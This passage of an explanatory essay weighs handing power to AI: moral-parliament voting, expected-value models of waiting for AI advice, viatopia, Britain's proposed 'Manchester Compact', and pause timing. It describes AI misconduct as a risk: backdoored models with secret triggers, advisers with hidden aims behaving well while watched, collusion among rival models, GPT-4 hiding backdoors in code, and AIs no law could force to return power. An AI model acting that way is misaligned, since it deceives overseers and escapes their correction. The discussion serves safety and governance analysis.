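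On these guesses, if the best future is worth 100, the unguided one is worth less than 1. A handover with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of a worthless one would be worth 2, which is more than leaving humans in charge. The essay doesn't recommend that gamble, and its figures are a better argument for patience. If people could still reach the best future after fifty years of testing AIs, they would lose very little by waiting, compared with the risk of handing over to the wrong ones. Bentham's Bulldog says the essay is mainly about whether to hand over, not when.

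### A parliament of moral theories

If there are moral truths, the AIs would try to discover and follow them. If there aren't, the essay's fallback is for them to act as a parliament of moral theories would, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if 50% of people would hold the total view, 30% a person-affecting view (on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people), and 20% a critical-level view, the imagined parliament's seats would be split in those proportions.

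The outcome depends on how the delegates vote. In the table, they choose what to do with some distant galaxies, and each group scores the options from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

| Use of the galaxies | Total view (50%) | Person-affecting view (30%) | Critical-level view (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast numbers of lives barely worth living | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Fewer lives, all excellent | 90 | 0 | 100 | 65 |
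| Use the resources for people who already exist | 0 | 100 | 60 | 42 |

If each delegate votes for a favourite, the first option wins with 50% of the votes. If the parliament adds up scores instead, the second option wins, and the largest group loses only 10 points. A superintelligence could work out these scores and look for a fourth option that everyone likes, but somebody would still have to choose the voting rule.

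Adding up scores also requires a common scale. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked an AI to criticise the essay, and its objection was that no neutral measure exists for comparing gains and losses across theories. A critical-level delegate might call the first option a catastrophe and score it −1,000, which would lower the option's weighted average from 50 to −150.

Another reader doubted that anyone could find out how many seats each theory should get, because the data on people's values don't exist. This reader had voted for Brexit and kept meeting people whose explanations of that vote were always wrong. A superintelligence could interview everyone at length, so the lack of data may be temporary. But it would also have to predict what each person would think after ideal reflection, and the prediction might depend on the order of the arguments, as with Nadia's two books.

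### Who controls the AIs, and could people take control back?

The most serious objection from Forethought's readers is that a handover could give power to companies and governments, because they can rewrite an AI in a way that nobody can rewrite a person. The essay proposes political rights for AIs as one route to a handover, which would let a company create a million loyal voters overnight. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by a company wouldn't be virtuous, and that the essay supports a handover only to virtuous AIs. The reader who raised the objection answered that a company could build virtuous AIs to win people's trust, wait for the handover, and then change them. The essay's tests wouldn't prevent this, because they take place before the handover.

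Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the same danger can take a hidden form: developers can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal, after which it serves somebody else. He thought nobody could yet reliably find such back doors, and urged governments to fund research on detecting them before their armies came to depend on AI.

As one safeguard, the essay suggests letting AIs act only when models from several rival developers agree on the plan. If each of three models has an independent 10% chance of serving a hidden master, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. Even then, a bad plan could pass only if the three masters wanted the same thing. But if one group corrupts all three models, the risk could be close to 10%. The essay also suggests having human and AI investigators look for collusion.

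Bentham's Bulldog would also like an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. The AI-written critique called this an illusion, because no law could force vastly more intelligent AIs to give up power. Well-meaning AIs would presumably obey the law, but people would have the least need to take power back from them. The process could still help if those AIs governed badly.

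The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that the AIs might hand decisions back, so people shouldn't dismantle their institutions. A commenter thought that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough. People learn to judge difficult decisions by making them, and officials who only review an AI's proposals would slowly lose that skill while their reviews still sounded competent. If the AIs did well, nobody would notice the loss, and keeping humans in practice would look like a waste of money. Airlines face a smaller version of this problem with pilots who rarely fly without an autopilot, so they make them practise in simulators.

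Some people object that a handover would deprive humans of their say even if it went well. Bentham's Bulldog answers that conscious digital minds may one day vastly outnumber humans, so keeping power in human hands would deprive far more beings of a say. That answer depends on whether digital minds would be conscious, which is still in dispute. Another answer is that humans could keep full control of the Solar System while AIs decided what happened elsewhere. This would leave most people with nearly everything they now care about.

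### Keeping the options open

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill proposes a goal that doesn't require knowing what the best future is. A viatopia is a state of society that is "on track for a near-best future". He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what to do in life, and to high ground, which lost walkers should climb before they choose a direction.

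He contrasts this with two other approaches. One is to describe an ideal society and aim for it, but most past utopias look horrible to later generations. The other, which Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this would fail during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once and people would have to decide which to tackle first.

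His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People should also have the time and motivation to reflect on their values, in debates where better arguments tend to win. The "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, is one version of a viatopia. Society would first make itself safe and then spend a long period working out what a good future would be.

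Viatopia relies more on repeated correction than on forecasting. A society that can change course can act before it settles population ethics, but people would still disagree about particular policies. For example, MacAskill asks whether to speed up AI, so that it cures diseases sooner, or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security. If society slows down, a patient who will die next year without a new drug loses every option, even if everyone else ends up with more.

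The British government wants a firmer rule. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Andy Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." He wants the G20 countries to agree on this in 2027, in a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good.

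Burnham was responding to a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. In the passages the MP Liam Byrne reproduces in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warns that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it is highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

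By that account, AI doesn't yet meet Bentham's Bulldog's first condition, so for now the essay and the prime minister recommend much the same thing. They disagree about whether humans should always stay in control. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that permanent human control is probably impossible once AIs are far more capable, and that it would preserve human moral mistakes. The essay also questions whether starting with humans in power, and perhaps handing power to AIs later, is safer than the reverse, since humans have kept harmful institutions going for centuries.

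The first order seems safer. Voters in 2100 could repeal the Manchester Compact if they had come to trust AIs, but they might be unable to repeal a handover. This advantage would disappear if humans used their control to set up something permanent, such as a dictatorship with an AI police force.

### When waiting is better than acting now

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. If the government acts now, it chooses correctly 60% of the time, so acting is worth 60. Waiting costs 10. With probability q, an AI adviser arrives in the meantime and raises the government's accuracy to 90%. Otherwise its accuracy stays at 60%. The value of waiting is

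100 × (0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)) − 10 = 50 + 30q

Waiting is better than acting when this is more than 60, which requires q to be above one third.

The dispute about superintelligence is largely about q, which differs from question to question. For the mathematical part of a school-admissions scheme, q might be 80%, which would make waiting worth 74. For the choice between futures A and Z, a sceptic might put q at 10%, which would make waiting worth only 53. So a government could sensibly wait for AI on one question and settle another by a vote this year.

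The calculation assumes that the government can't switch policies later. Suppose instead that it can, that switching reduces the value of the outcome by 10, and that starting with the wrong policy does no other harm. A later adviser who is right 90% of the time would contradict the government's first choice 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), so switching would reduce the value by 4.2 on average. Acting now is then worth 60 + 25.8q, which is more than the value of waiting for every value of q.

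| Situation | Acting now | Waiting | Waiting is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is final | 60 | 50 + 30q | q is above 1/3 |
| The government can switch later for 10 | 60 + 25.8q | 50 + 30q | Never |
| The choice is final and a mistake is worth −200 | −20 | −30 + 90q | q is above 1/9 |
| The choice is final, with a 25% chance of losing it by waiting | 60 | 35 + 22.5q | Never |

In the third row, the mistake is a permanent disaster, so even a small chance of better advice justifies the delay. An irreversible handover of power belongs in this row. In the last row, there is a 25% chance that somebody else will choose first and get it wrong. A government in that position should act now even if a good adviser is certain to come.

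### An adviser nobody can check

The example also assumes that the government can recognise a good adviser. Suppose that an adviser always arrives and always sounds convincing. With probability q, it is right 90% of the time. Otherwise it has hidden aims and is right only 30% of the time. If the government waits and follows the advice, the value is

100 × (0.9q + 0.3(1 − q)) − 10 = 20 + 60q

Now waiting is better only when q is above two thirds, twice the earlier threshold. If q is 60%, a government that has already waited should follow the advice, which is right 66% of the time, but it would have done better not to wait.

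A test helps only if good and bad advisers tend to get different results. An adviser with hidden aims has reason to behave well while people are watching, so good behaviour may leave q almost unchanged. Examining an AI's internal workings for its motives, the essay's other suggestion, would provide better evidence if the methods were reliable.

Philosophy is the hardest case because, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, people generally can't verify the answers. Fin Moorhouse and Bentham's Bulldog discussed on Forethought's podcast how rewarding AIs for answers that look sensible could make matters worse. If developers reject every moral conclusion that strikes them as weird, they may end up with AIs that permanently repeat mediocre conclusions.

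Shulman gives a simpler example of why people might distrust an adviser. Someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and it recommends a rule that suits OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours that a person or a weaker AI might still get useful help from a stronger AI they don't trust by making it show its evidence and answer questions. Following an argument is often easier than finding it, so they might be able to catch the stronger AI if it lies. He mentioned an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 try to hide back doors in code, and their checks helped but weren't perfect. If a moral argument rests on an intuition about the value of a life, questioning the AI could expose contradictions but couldn't show that the intuition was right.

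### Decisions that can't wait for superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, accepts that people should leave some work to later AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending much more on searching for drugs by hand. But some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later.

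Some other problems will arise later but require decisions early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and Forethought expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, the last important one having lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and better AI wouldn't necessarily speed up the humans involved. Politicians and chief executives also stay in office for years, so people who will hold power when superintelligence arrives may be taking up their posts now.

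Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of being first to superintelligence and controlling all the world's resources, and its rivals offer it a guaranteed 20% share instead. If the value of resources grows with their square root, so each additional share adds less, the guarantee is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the country should accept. A superintelligence could draft a fairer treaty after the race, but the winner would have no reason to sign it, because keeping everything would then be worth 1.

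People can sometimes postpone the deadline for a decision. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. Countries could then use superintelligence to think about who should own other star systems before anyone claims them.

Another option is to develop AI that gives good advice sooner. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues for speeding up AI that helps people understand the world, such as forecasters and policy analysts, relative to AI that builds new technology. Companies already have strong reasons to work on the second kind, which is also easier to improve because engineers quickly find out whether a machine works. Proposed projects include having AI write and grade huge numbers of forecasting questions, and training models only on old data, then testing them on what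 happened next.

The same piece suggests measuring whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to an AI about it. This would expose an AI that misleads people without saying anything false. It adds that people will support truth-seeking AI more readily before they learn which of their beliefs it contradicts.

In the waiting example, such work raises q, and an increase from 25% to 50% would change the decision from acting now to waiting. But the advice must also reach the people who decide. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. They recommended changing the rules before the important decisions have to be made.

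### When a pause is worth most

Pausing AI development is another way of waiting. In 2023, many researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't have supported it, although he agreed with a later letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks a pause would be most useful when AI is most powerful and improving fastest. Having two years instead of two months to make an AI safe could matter enormously then. If AI research were moving ten times faster, a six-month pause would delay as much progress as the field now makes in five years.

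Shulman also worries that an early pause would use up the willingness to pause later. If only the most cautious companies stopped, the least cautious would catch up, and the closer race would tempt everyone to cut corners on safety. He would prefer an international deal that slows progress at the most dangerous stage. His second choice is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to take extra months for safety. The worst case is a very close race between companies. He said he might see an early pause differently if it bound all the great powers.

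One difficulty with this plan is that nobody will announce when the most dangerous stage has begun. People who save their only pause for the best moment may miss that moment, or find that AI has already become too powerful to stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for the pause, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

Shulman was speaking in 2024, and conditions are now closer to those in which he thinks a pause would be most valuable. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, as quoted by Byrne, companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development." His case against an early pause is therefore weaker now. But his main question about any pause was what people would do during it. If they spent the time testing AIs for hidden aims and negotiating a treaty, they could raise q. If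 they only waited, they would lose the 10 and face the same choice with the same 60% accuracy.
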